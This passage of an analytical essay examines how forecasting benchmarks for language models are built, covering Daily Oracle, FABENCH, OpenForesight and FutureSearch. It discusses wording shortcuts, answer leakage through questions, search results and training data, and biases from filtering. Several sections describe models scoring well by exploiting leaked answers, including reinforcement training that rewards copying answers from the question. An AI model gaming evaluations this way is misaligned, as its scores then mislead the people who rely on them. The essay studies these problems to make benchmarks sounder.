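| Manifold | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% | 10% |

On either reading, Daily Oracle is much easier to guess than the human-written sets. Paleka and colleagues made the rebuilt set by repeating the Daily Oracle method with a newer model, DeepSeek V3, and better prompts. If the 80% belongs to the four-choice questions, these improvements removed a large part of the problem. But 55% accuracy is still more than twice what random guessing would achieve.

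The invented options may explain some of this. Dai and colleagues found that chatbots beat random guessing by a wider margin on multiple-choice questions than on true/false ones, and they suggest that the wrong options a model writes may have been less likely than the true answer. One question about how much Apple's share price would rise in the first half of 2024 included 149.5% as an option. Few people who follow the company would have considered that, and a chatbot can rule it out without forecasting.

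Some of DeBERTa's accuracy may come from knowledge rather than shortcuts. Daily Oracle's questions repeatedly cover the same ongoing stories, so a model can learn facts from earlier questions that help it answer later ones. Even a small model has also learned some ordinary facts, such as which companies are large. Both effects should help on Metaculus and Manifold questions too, where DeBERTa did only slightly better than guessing. However, Daily Oracle is unusually large, and a model learns more from a larger set, so a fairer comparison would train on the same number of questions from each source.

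Chatbots that had not trained on the set did worse than DeBERTa. Without access to news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models Dai and colleagues tested, got 64% on true/false questions and 62% on multiple-choice questions from 2024. GPT-4 got 57% and 52%. So these shortcuts do not automatically raise every model's score. They matter most when developers train a forecasting model on questions made in the same way as the test, because the model can learn the question writer's habits and appear to have learned to forecast.

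### What a stable mix is good for

Dai and colleagues can reasonably defend their approach, because they wanted to know how a model's accuracy changes as its knowledge ages, and a steady supply of similar questions suits that purpose better than a representative sample. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, average accuracy across the models they tested fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice.

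As an alternative to their own machine-written questions, Dai and colleagues also tested models on yes/no questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected from forecasting platforms. Balancing the answers left 12,438 questions. Accuracy fluctuated too much to show a trend, because the platforms supplied an average of only 40 questions a month before October 2022 and many questions were poorly defined. In a random sample of 50 unfiltered questions, only 28% were well defined. Dai and colleagues criticize FreshBench for much the same reasons. They claim only that their own questions are more uniform, not that machine-written questions are better in general.

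Shortcuts in the questions may cause Daily Oracle to understate how quickly models go out of date. Suppose a model can answer half the questions from their wording. Those questions stay easy however old the model's knowledge becomes, so a 20-point fall in accuracy on the other half lowers overall accuracy by only 10 points. A bias that raised every month's accuracy by the same amount would not affect the measured change from month to month.

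The bias can also change when a different model writes the questions. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions until September 2024 and GPT-4o afterwards, and they replaced the model that does the summaries and filtering at the same time. They acknowledge that if they don't upgrade the question writer, it could become outdated, introduce its own biases and make the test less reliable. But upgrading it could also change the measured accuracy. Running the old and new question writers on the same articles for a few months would show how large that change is.

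The Daily Oracle paper acknowledges that news-based questions leave out events that could have happened but never did. A steady supply of questions doesn't correct this omission, so Daily Oracle results are weak evidence about how often a model would be right on questions people ask in advance.

### Writing about the past without the answer

A question is outcome-blind if its writer had no access to the answer. Live tests meet this condition but require waiting for the outcomes, which took more than three months for FutureSearch's questions.

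Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, try to get outcome-blind questions without waiting for events to resolve. The first release of their backtest, FABENCH, has 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. AI agents, which are models that can search and use other tools, wrote 254 of them. The agents used news and calendars published before that date to find events that were still pending then. The other 33 questions came from Polymarket markets that were open at the time.

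Many of the questions are about scheduled figures. One is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. The choice of 0.6% matters. A writer who had already seen the new figure could set the threshold just above or just below it and so decide the answer. FABENCH uses fixed rules instead:

| Type of question | Threshold |
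|---|---|
| Official statistics | The latest first-published value |
| Central bank decisions | The interest rate in force |
| Company earnings | The midpoint of the company's own guidance, or last year's earnings per share if there is none |
| Market prices | The closing price on 30 June |
| Weather | The same month of 2025, or the official normal |
| Film openings | The opening of the previous film in the series |

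Wang and colleagues also took the 45 companies for the earnings questions in a fixed order from lists published before July, so the writer could not pick companies that went on to do well. The rules can still favour one answer. For example, a company whose profits usually grow is likely to beat last year's earnings. But a forecaster can know that in advance, and it helps with real forecasts too.

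The first release of FABENCH does not fully meet its own standard, because Wang and colleagues disclose that outcomes were visible while some questions were being written. In the first round, the agents searched the open web with no date limit. That round covered geopolitics, sport, culture, weather and some of the health questions, or between 56 and 77 of the 254 agent-written questions. In the second round, the agents used only sources dated before 1 July. Despite the first round, Wang and colleagues mark FABENCH as outcome-blind and Daily Oracle as not in a table comparing forecasting tests.

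The five affected subjects had about the same share of Yes answers as the other four. The percentages that Wang and colleagues publish for each subject imply that 53 of 85 questions (62.4%) resolved Yes in the affected subjects, and 125 of 202 (61.9%) in the others. If the open web had led the agents to ask about things that happened, as in Daily Oracle, the share should have been higher in the affected subjects. This comparison is rough, because the subjects differ and the counts include Polymarket questions and the second-round health questions. A writer who knows the outcome can also make a question easier or harder without changing the share of Yes answers.

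FABENCH's questions are hard for recent models. GPT-6 Astra scored best when it could search both a news archive and the web, with a Brier score of about 0.173. Always forecasting the set's base rate of 62% would score 0.236, which gives GPT-6 Astra a skill score of about 27%. Without any search, eight models scored between 0.202 and 0.247, and two of them did worse than the base-rate forecast. These scores are weak evidence that the questions' wording does little to help predict the answers. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on Daily Oracle's true/false questions, even though DeBERTa could learn a lot about the answers from their wording. Repeating the DeBERTa test on FABENCH would require many more than 287 questions.

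### The skew of questions about the future

Hiding the outcome from the writer keeps a and b equal, but it does not make the questions representative. Base rates differ widely even among question sets written before the outcomes were known.

| Question set | Who wrote the questions | Share of Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| FABENCH, March 2026 | AI agents | 63% |
| FABENCH, July 2026 | AI agents, plus 33 from Polymarket | 62% |
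| Platform questions from Halawi and colleagues, since 2020, unfiltered | People | 39% |
| FutureSearch | AI agents | 29% |
| Polymarket questions for March 2026 | People | 22% |

The March figures come from an earlier run in which Wang and colleagues built two question sets for the same month, one written by agents and one taken from Polymarket. The share of Yes answers was nearly three times as high in the agents' set. Both shares are correct for their own sets, which include different events. But a model that tends to predict Yes would look much better on the agents' set than on the Polymarket set.

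One recurring kind of question partly explains FutureSearch's low share. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within the next three months "almost invariably resolve NO", because such institutions, especially governments, are slow to do what they announce. Examples include questions about deadlines for putting European Union policies into effect, and about whether Canada Post and its union would ratify collective agreements by certain dates. They found the pattern by reading through questions and outcomes, and do not report how many questions fit it.

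The pattern arises because the questions are written before the outcome is known. News about the future consists largely of announcements, so a model writing questions about the future will often ask whether someone will do what they announced. FutureSearch also required every question to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025, which was too soon for many official plans to be carried out.

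Outdated information can push answers toward No as well. In early experiments, Bosse and colleagues found that models without web access proposed plausible questions with false premises, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its operator had already postponed it to 2026. The researchers therefore had an agent research each seed before proposing one to seven questions.

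An example shows how much one such pattern can contribute to a score. Suppose 30% of FutureSearch's questions were about announced plans, and 3% of those resolved Yes. About 40% of the remaining questions would need to resolve Yes for the overall rate to be 29%. A forecaster who answered 3% to every question about an announced plan and 40% to everything else would get a Brier score of about 0.177 and a skill score of 14%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

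Knowing that institutions are slow is real forecasting knowledge, unlike knowing how Daily Oracle produces its questions. It would help a company plan around a new regulation. But if many questions on a test can be answered with this same insight, a high score would be less informative about skill at forecasting elections or wars.

The forecasts of the models in the study seem not to fully reflect this insight. Each model's average forecast was between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the answers were Yes. A gap of that size adds at least 0.006 to 0.016 to the calibration part of the Brier score, which ranged from 0.013 to 0.026 across the models. The lean toward Yes could therefore account for much of their calibration error. Bosse and colleagues do not give separate average forecasts for questions about announced plans, so it is unclear whether such plans caused the lean.

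Announced plans sometimes happen on time. In FABENCH, 78% of the technology questions resolved Yes, the highest share of any subject. Wang and colleagues note that questions in technology, health and culture often ask whether an announced event, such as a model release or a film opening, will happen as planned. A company that has set a release date is usually much closer to finishing than a government that has announced an intention. A model that learned from FutureSearch's questions to doubt every announcement would probably do badly on these questions.

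## Keeping the answer out of the question and the search results

A model that writes a question from a report of the outcome can easily copy the answer into the question. This is the simplest form of leakage, meaning any way that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. In a backtest, the forecaster can also get the answer from a search engine or from its own training. A leak can supply the answer itself, while the wording shortcuts in Daily Oracle only made answers easier to guess.

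### Removing answers from OpenForesight

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes in unusual detail how Chandak and colleagues removed leaked answers from OpenForesight, their set of short-answer questions. They used DeepSeek V3 to write three questions from each of 248,321 news articles, then used a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, to check, select and rewrite the questions.

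| Step | Questions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek writes three questions per article | 744,963 | 100% |
| Llama rejects invalid questions, mostly because the article does not clearly settle the answer | 295,274 | 40% |
| Llama keeps the best question from each article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Llama rewrites leaked answers, and a text search discards questions that still contain them | 150,500 | 20% |
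| A filter removes unsuitable types of answer, such as numbers | 62,279 | 8% |
| A filter removes questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

DeepSeek had instructions, partly in capital letters, to keep the answer out of the background and the resolution rule. But more than 40% of the questions Llama selected, about 63,000, contained the answer word for word. Llama eliminated roughly 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and the search for the exact answer text removed the rest. The whole step discarded only 6,760 questions, so most of those that had contained the answer stayed in the set with new wording.

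Leaks on this scale would make a test nearly meaningless. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on OpenForesight answered 33% of the questions correctly on a separate, carefully cleaned test set. If 40% of those questions had contained the answer and the model had copied it every time, it would have scored 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.33, or about 60%.

Searching a question for the exact text of its answer misses hints. One question, from a set that Chandak and colleagues built in much the same way to check their training, asked who would give Harvard one week to produce records on its exchange visitors. The answer was Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The background did not name him, but it said that the Secretary of State periodically issues such directives. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, who had made a similar demand according to the news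 articles it was given. Late in training, it used the background's mention of the office and answered Rubio with 70% confidence. The model read carefully, but someone writing the question before the event might not have known which department would act.

Two of the five sample questions in the paper also seem to contain their answers. One asks which country will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana Transfer Scheme, and the answer is Botswana. The other asks which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025, and its background mentions that South Africa holds the presidency. The paper prints shortened versions, so the full questions may not have had this problem.

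To measure how leaks affect training, Chandak and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different versions of the questions. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The model got worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions and better after training on 30,000 with the leaks removed. This is probably because copying a leaked answer earns the reward, so the model learns to look for the answer in the question instead of weighing evidence. A third copy, trained on only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, improved even more. Those questions all came from *Forbes*, so the source may have helped as well as the filters.

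### When the news arrives late

A news article may report an event weeks or months after it happened. If the tester treats the publication date as the date of the outcome, forecasters can look up the answer. Suppose a company appoints a chief executive on 1 March and a magazine mentions the appointment on 10 June. A question written from that article would resolve on 10 June. Chandak and colleagues let forecasters use articles published up to one month before the resolution date, in this case 10 May. By then, articles naming the new chief executive would have been appearing for two months.

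Their basic remedy is to have the question writer propose a resolution date, then use the earlier of that date and the article's publication date. This works only if the article makes clear when the event happened and the question writer identifies the date correctly. For the test set, they also used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each question could have been answered. Only about 70% of the original dates were within a month of the date the search model found. A one-month gap gives no protection when the recorded date is more than a month late.

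Chandak and colleagues then removed questions that had actually resolved before May 2025 and checked the rest by hand, rejecting, among others, those about facts that were already established. Only 302 of the original 1,000 questions passed all the checks.

This cleaning also shifted the mix of questions toward earlier months. The original set had roughly equal numbers from each month between May and August, but the final set had 94 questions from May and 47 from August. Models did gradually worse on later months, so the final set makes their average performance look somewhat better than an even spread would.

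The much larger training set got only the basic remedy because searching for every date would have cost too much, so the answers to some of its questions can probably be looked up. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that late reporting can make events such as scientific breakthroughs easier to "predict", but they argue that this should not affect comparisons between models, which is true only if every model benefits equally from a leak.

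### What a date filter lets through

Forecasters do better with recent news, so many backtests let them search the web with a date filter set to before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether such filters work. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They then collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the filter set to before the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions.

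Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rated how much each page revealed about the outcome. About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. The table shows how many questions had at least one page with each rating.

| Most revealing page found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| At least some later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
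| At least a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are reasonably reliable. Two people rated 134 of the pages, and their ratings matched the model's on 76% of them. Most of the mismatched ratings differed by only one level.

Some leaks came from pages whose owners kept updating them. For a question about North Korean missile launches that opened in 2021, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. The dates on pages can also be wrong. One page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Even an omission can reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that lists no war is strong evidence that no war began before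 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much these pages improve forecasts by giving gpt-oss-120b different selections of them. They used 93 yes/no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with at least a weak hint | 9.6 | 0.128 |
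| Pages with at least a major clue | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer itself | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The clean pages barely helped, while five leaky pages cut the score by more than half (lower is better). Adding pages with major clues to the pages that gave the answer improved the score further, perhaps because the clues confirmed the answer.

These results exaggerate the effect on an ordinary backtest. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer, and a real forecaster would read such pages mixed in with many others. If the drop of 0.134 applied to the 41% of questions whose answers appeared in Google's results, and the other scores stayed the same, the average score would fall by about 0.055. That is still larger than the gap between the best and worst models that Bosse and colleagues tested.

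The audit used questions that people wrote. Questions that a model writes from news reports of the outcome may well leak more, because at least one article containing the answer must exist. By contrast, many questions on forecasting platforms resolve No because nothing happened, and often nobody writes an article about that.

Search results for older questions also tend to leak more, because website owners have had longer to update the pages. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. In a question set that covers several years, this difference could make a model look better at forecasting events in 2021 than in 2025 for reasons unrelated to skill.

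Dropping every question with a major clue in the search results would remove 71% of the set. The remaining questions would probably be about subjects with fewer web pages, or pages that people update less often, so removing the leakage this way would introduce a selection bias against well-covered events.

Filtering the pages instead has a less obvious drawback. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. The original version could have misled a forecaster at the time. If the filter removes the updated page, the forecaster in the backtest never sees the misleading version and may look more skilled than it is.

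A fixed archive of old pages keeps out later updates. OpenForesight uses one, and El Lahib and colleagues recommend the approach. However, later events may still affect the order of the search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominent in the results, though it became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suspect that search engines use later knowledge to rank old pages. An earlier FutureSearch test had this weakness because it returned only stored pages but ranked them with Google's current search engine. Simple keyword matching would avoid the problem but would often find worse evidence.

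### A report that found little leakage

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *AIA Forecaster*. They built a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater and tested it on past ForecastBench questions, with search restricted by date. They had a model check 4,411 search responses for information from after the cutoff date, and it flagged 236. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 1.65% of all responses contained such information.

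The leaks seemed to have almost no effect on the results. The system's Brier score was 0.1159 with all responses and 0.1161 without the flagged ones. In a stricter check, Alur and colleagues replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags, and the score rose only to 0.1166.

The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because one study counts responses and the other counts questions. If 1.65% of responses leak independently, a forecaster who reads ten responses per question will see a leak on about 15% of questions, and one who reads 100 will see a leak on about 81%. Real leaks cluster on certain questions, so the true figures would be lower, but a small share of responses can still affect a large share of questions.

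The 1.65% estimate may also be too low. The model had flagged 16% of the responses in the sample checked by hand but only 5% of the full collection, so the sample under-represented unflagged responses. Nine of the 421 unflagged responses in the sample leaked. If the same rate holds for all unflagged responses, about 3% of the full collection leaked and the model missed around two-thirds of those leaks. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but removing the flagged responses may have left most of the leakage in place. Alur and colleagues had also blocked several web pages that often leaked, such as Wikipedia biographies of chess players, so their result describes a system they had already partly cleaned.

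The effect of leakage also depends on the forecaster. Alur and colleagues tested several models on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.1076, ahead of the market price at 0.1106 and OpenAI's o3 at 0.1242. But 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues called its lead "a mirage" and concluded that it was better than the other models at exploiting leaks.

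This is evidence against the argument that leakage leaves comparisons between models intact. It also affects how to interpret El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, which used the same model to make forecasts, because other models might gain less from the same leaky pages.

Alur and colleagues' best evidence comes from their live test, where leakage was impossible. On 64 questions that resolved within days, their system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The market price scored 0.111, but the test was too small to show whether the system was better than the market. Search can therefore be very useful without leaks, even though the clean pages in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment hardly helped.

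### What the forecaster already knows

A forecaster without search may still have learned the outcome in training, and even a model's stated knowledge cutoff can be hard to find. Alur and colleagues give o3's cutoff as 31 May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and when Chandak and colleagues asked the model for one, its most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. They instead tested it on events after its release in April 2025.

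Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs, so the gap often ends close to the release date anyway. Even then, a system prompt can include later news. The one for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how much it helps to tell a model to ignore later events. They gave nine models questions that had resolved either before all their cutoffs or after all of them. The models did better on the earlier questions, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered events,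 such as elections, are harder for a model to set aside.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. About 98% of the reasoning written under the instruction did not refer to later events, but the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length.

Part of the gap could exist because the earlier and later questions differed in difficulty. To rule this out, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, which had probably seen the outcomes in training, had a Brier score of 0.136, and GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither had seen.

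This comparison is suggestive, but DeepSeek's later cutoff also gave it more legitimate knowledge of events leading up to the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports a test of five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. Relative to the crowd's forecasts, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half. Testers often treat this pattern as a sign of leakage, but none of the models could have learned the answers in training. They did worse on the later questions because their knowledge was more out of date.

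### Why surprising, well-covered events leak most

Zhang and Stadie also propose a simple model of partial recall. Let h be the honest forecast, which the forecaster would make from legitimate information alone, and let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. The weight w measures how strongly remembered information pulls the forecast toward the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wy

With w at 0 the forecaster remembers nothing useful, and with w at 1 it simply repeats the outcome. Subtracting y from both sides shows that the error shrinks to (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so it becomes

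(1 − w)²(h − y)²

The score therefore falls by w(2 − w) times its honest value. Suppose an honest forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and the event happens. If w is 0.3, the forecast becomes 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51, and the Brier score drops from 0.49 to 0.24. A fairly weak memory therefore removes about half of the honest score, and a w of 0.5 would remove three-quarters.

The size of the fall depends on how surprising the outcome was and how much the model has memorized about it, which depends partly on news coverage. The table applies the formula to four events that all happened.

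| Event | Honest forecast | w | Honest Brier score | Score with recall | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising, heavily covered | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Surprising, obscure | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Expected, heavily covered | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Expected, obscure | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

An example from finance shows how strong recall can be. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99%. Kodak's shares had jumped by as much as 318% that day, after the company announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, a story that got intense coverage.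 Across all companies, the model's probability of naming a direction fell almost to zero for dates after its training cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie tested their formula by deliberately leaking answers to a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same material, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. This gave both copies the same background knowledge while teaching only one of them the answers.

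With 64 documents per question, learning the answers improved the Brier score by an average of 0.063. A single document per question improved it by about 0.01. The gain from 64 documents was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, so leakage helped most where forecasts made without it were worst.

However, the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions because the model learned less from the documents when the outcome was very surprising. The experiment also used only one base model and relatively light training, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

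Evidence of remembered outcomes in leading models is more limited. Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden change at each model's cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually after that date while knowledge of outcomes should stop abruptly. They found a clear change for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over comparison forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. When compared with other models, however, four leading models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant change at their cutoffs. These comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or larger, so smaller leaks remain possible.

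Machine-written questions could also trigger less recall than familiar human-written ones. Zhang and Stadie discuss other research in which models' performance on machine-written or machine-reworded questions did not drop after the cutoff, even though the models had seen the underlying information. They suggest that rewording lowers w, but warn that steady scores do not prove a backtest is free of leaks.

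The choice of source material has the opposite effect, because journalists favour surprising events and a model's training data contains more about the events they cover heavily. Suppose these surprising, heavily covered events make up 2% of the target population but 20% of a news-based question set. Assume their honest Brier score is 0.81 and recall reduces it by 0.61, as in the table, while every other question has an honest score of 0.10 that recall reduces by 0.01.

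| | Honest Brier score | Score with recall | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 0.114 | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| News-based question set | 0.242 | 0.112 | 0.130 |

Leakage improves the score about six times as much on the news-based set as on the target population, which hides how difficult the news-based set is. A forecaster that couldn't recall any answers would do barely better on that set than by answering 50% every time. With recall, the same forecaster appears nearly as good there as on the target population.

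## Filtering for difficulty and quality

A question can be free of leaks and still be useless in a test if its answer is obvious or nobody will be able to establish it. Testers therefore generate far more questions than they need and discard most of them. The questions that remain are better, but the set as a whole is shaped by the judgement of whoever chose them.

### Why testers discard so much

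Even human-written questions need heavy filtering. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, many of them too local or personal to test forecasting ability. Dropping thinly traded markets and then screening the rest for relevance left 392, or about 4%. Machine-written questions also need heavy filtering, and Chandak and colleagues rejected 60% of theirs at the first check.

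Trivial questions also don't help to separate forecasters. If two forecasters both give an event a 1% chance, they get the same score on it. When a share t of the questions is trivial in this way, a test needs about 1/(1 − t) times as many questions to detect the same difference in skill. In the earlier example, it took about 660 questions to tell the 70% forecaster from the 60% forecaster. If three-quarters of the set were trivial, it would take about 2,650.

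Filtering also takes fairly little work. FutureSearch found checking a question much easier than writing a good one, and says generating hard questions costs far less than forecasting them at an expert level.

### How FutureSearch's verifiers work

Bosse and colleagues used one web-searching agent to draft rough questions from their seeds and a second agent to turn each draft into a complete question, producing the 14,073 candidates. Four verifiers, also agents with web access, then judged every candidate.

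| Verifier | What it judges | Result needed to stay in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgement should improve the forecast | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Ambiguity | Whether informed readers would agree on the outcome | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could establish the answer | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
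| Forecast | How likely the event is | None in the end |

Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions to which the fourth verifier gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but they kept them because there were so few. Finally, a program grouped similar questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for duplicates within each group. These steps left 1,499 questions. The paper does not report how many questions each step removed, so it is unclear which verifier removed the most.

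Requiring the top grade from all three verifiers is strict. A question that any of them graded only "good" was rejected, even though the instructions defined "good" as suitable for a public forecasting tournament, perhaps with some issues. If each verifier had a 70% chance of giving a sound question the top grade, and their verdicts were independent, only 34% of sound questions would pass.

Selection for difficulty starts even earlier, in the instructions for writing questions. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions to which a reasonable forecaster would assign a probability between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. They also wanted two excellent forecasters to be able to differ by 20 percentage points without either being clearly wrong. They told the second agent to move numerical thresholds to where the outcome was most uncertain, even if this changed the original question.

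The agents had instructions to avoid questions that a forecaster could answer about as well as anyone by looking up a market price or a base rate, such as whether a large earthquake will happen. A few such questions seem to have got through. The sample questions include whether at least three solar flares of the strongest class would occur by the end of the year and whether Spain's ten-year bond yield would be below France's. Still, the instructions steer Bosse and colleagues' set away from routine forecasting, which makes up a large part of its rival, ForecastBench.

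### Checking the verifiers' choices

Expert forecasters rated 149 of the finished questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and called 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. So they rejected about a quarter of the sample, even though these questions had received top grades from the verifiers. If the sample is typical, the experts would consider about 250 of the 1,499 questions trivial or uninteresting.

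The experts did not rate any rejected candidates, so their ratings cannot be used to estimate how many good questions the verifiers threw out, which could be thousands. Random losses would not matter much, but a verifier that repeatedly misjudges one kind of question could remove most of that kind.

Dai and colleagues similarly checked Daily Oracle's filter against the average scores of four human raters and found 85% agreement on which questions to accept. This agreement is less impressive if both accepted most of the questions, because they would then often agree by chance. The raters agreed only modestly with one another (average kappa of 0.26 across all criteria).

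In their second check, Bosse and colleagues found that stronger models scored better. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and GPT-5 beat its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, in 99.1% of the samples. Both comparisons are fairly well controlled because all three models used the same research, which GPT-5 had gathered.

More effort also seemed to help. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also had forecasts on several narrower questions about the same event. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of the resamples. However, the research for the narrower questions took place two days after the main research, so some of the gain may come from newer information.

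These results are good evidence that the questions measure something related to forecasting skill, but much weaker evidence that the set is representative. A test of only court case questions would probably also rank GPT-5 above GPT-5 Mini.

### Questions that only look uncertain

The scores suggest that the questions were less uncertain than the instructions specified. If every question's probability had been between 30% and 70%, given the information available to forecasters, even a perfect forecaster could not have expected a Brier score below 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, which is what a perfect forecaster would expect on events with a 16% or 84% chance.

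Part of the explanation may be that many questions were outside the ideal range from the start. Another part may be the delay between writing and forecasting. Bosse and colleagues generated the questions by 2 October 2025 and began the forecasters' research on 21 October. One question was whether the US government would have a shutdown of at least five days between 15 October and 31 December. A shutdown began on 1 October and had not ended by 21 October, so the answer was probably known before any model made a forecast.

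The rest of the difference may come from information the writer lacked. An event can look like a toss-up after a few searches and become fairly predictable after twenty. The quality verifier favours such questions because it checks whether more research should change the forecast. The set is therefore good at rewarding research, but it probably contains too few events that remain toss-ups however much anyone reads, and too few that are obvious from the start.

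### Selecting on a noisy estimate

Nobody can observe a question's true difficulty, so a filter has to use an estimate. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidate questions, 900 are about unlikely events with a 10% chance and 100 are about toss-ups with a 50% chance. If a judge sorts each kind correctly 90% of the time and keeps only the questions it labels toss-ups, it will keep about 90 of each kind.

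The judge keeps 90 of the real toss-ups, but it also misclassifies 90 of the unlikely events as toss-ups. Half of the resulting set is therefore easy, even though the judge is right nine times out of ten. In that set, 30% of the answers are Yes, compared with 50% for real toss-ups.

Suppose two forecasters are as accurate as the judge. Each answers 50% when it classifies an event as a toss-up and 10% otherwise, and each misclassifies one event in ten. The first makes the same mistakes as the judge, while the second's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

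| Questions in the test | Number | Share of Yes answers | Brier score with the judge's mistakes | Brier score with unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 14% | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Only real toss-ups | 100 | 50% | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| What the judge takes for toss-ups | 180 | 30% | 0.250 | 0.186 |

Selecting questions by the judge's estimate of difficulty makes the first forecaster look much worse than the second, although they are equally skilled. Every unlikely event in the filtered set is there because the judge overestimated its probability, and the first forecaster makes the same overestimates. Selecting by true difficulty would make the test harder for both forecasters equally.

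The first forecaster also appears to lean strongly toward Yes. Its average forecast on the filtered set is 50%, 20 points above the share of Yes answers, but across all 1,000 candidates its average is only three points too high. The second forecaster has the same three-point lean across all candidates but none on the filtered set.

### When the judge leans toward Yes

FutureSearch's results look a little like this example. The five models' average forecasts were 8 to 13 percentage points above the share of questions that resolved Yes, which was 29%. Bosse and colleagues describe this as a bias toward predicting Yes, but they do not test whether their filtering contributed to it, so any link to filtering is an inference.

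If the agents that wrote and judged the questions had the same lean as the forecasters, they would have aimed at the wrong level of uncertainty. With a lean that overestimates each event's chance by ten points, a filter meant to keep events with a 30% to 70% chance would actually keep those with a 20% to 60% chance. It would keep an event with a 25% chance, which would look like 35%, and reject one with a 65% chance, which would look like 75%.

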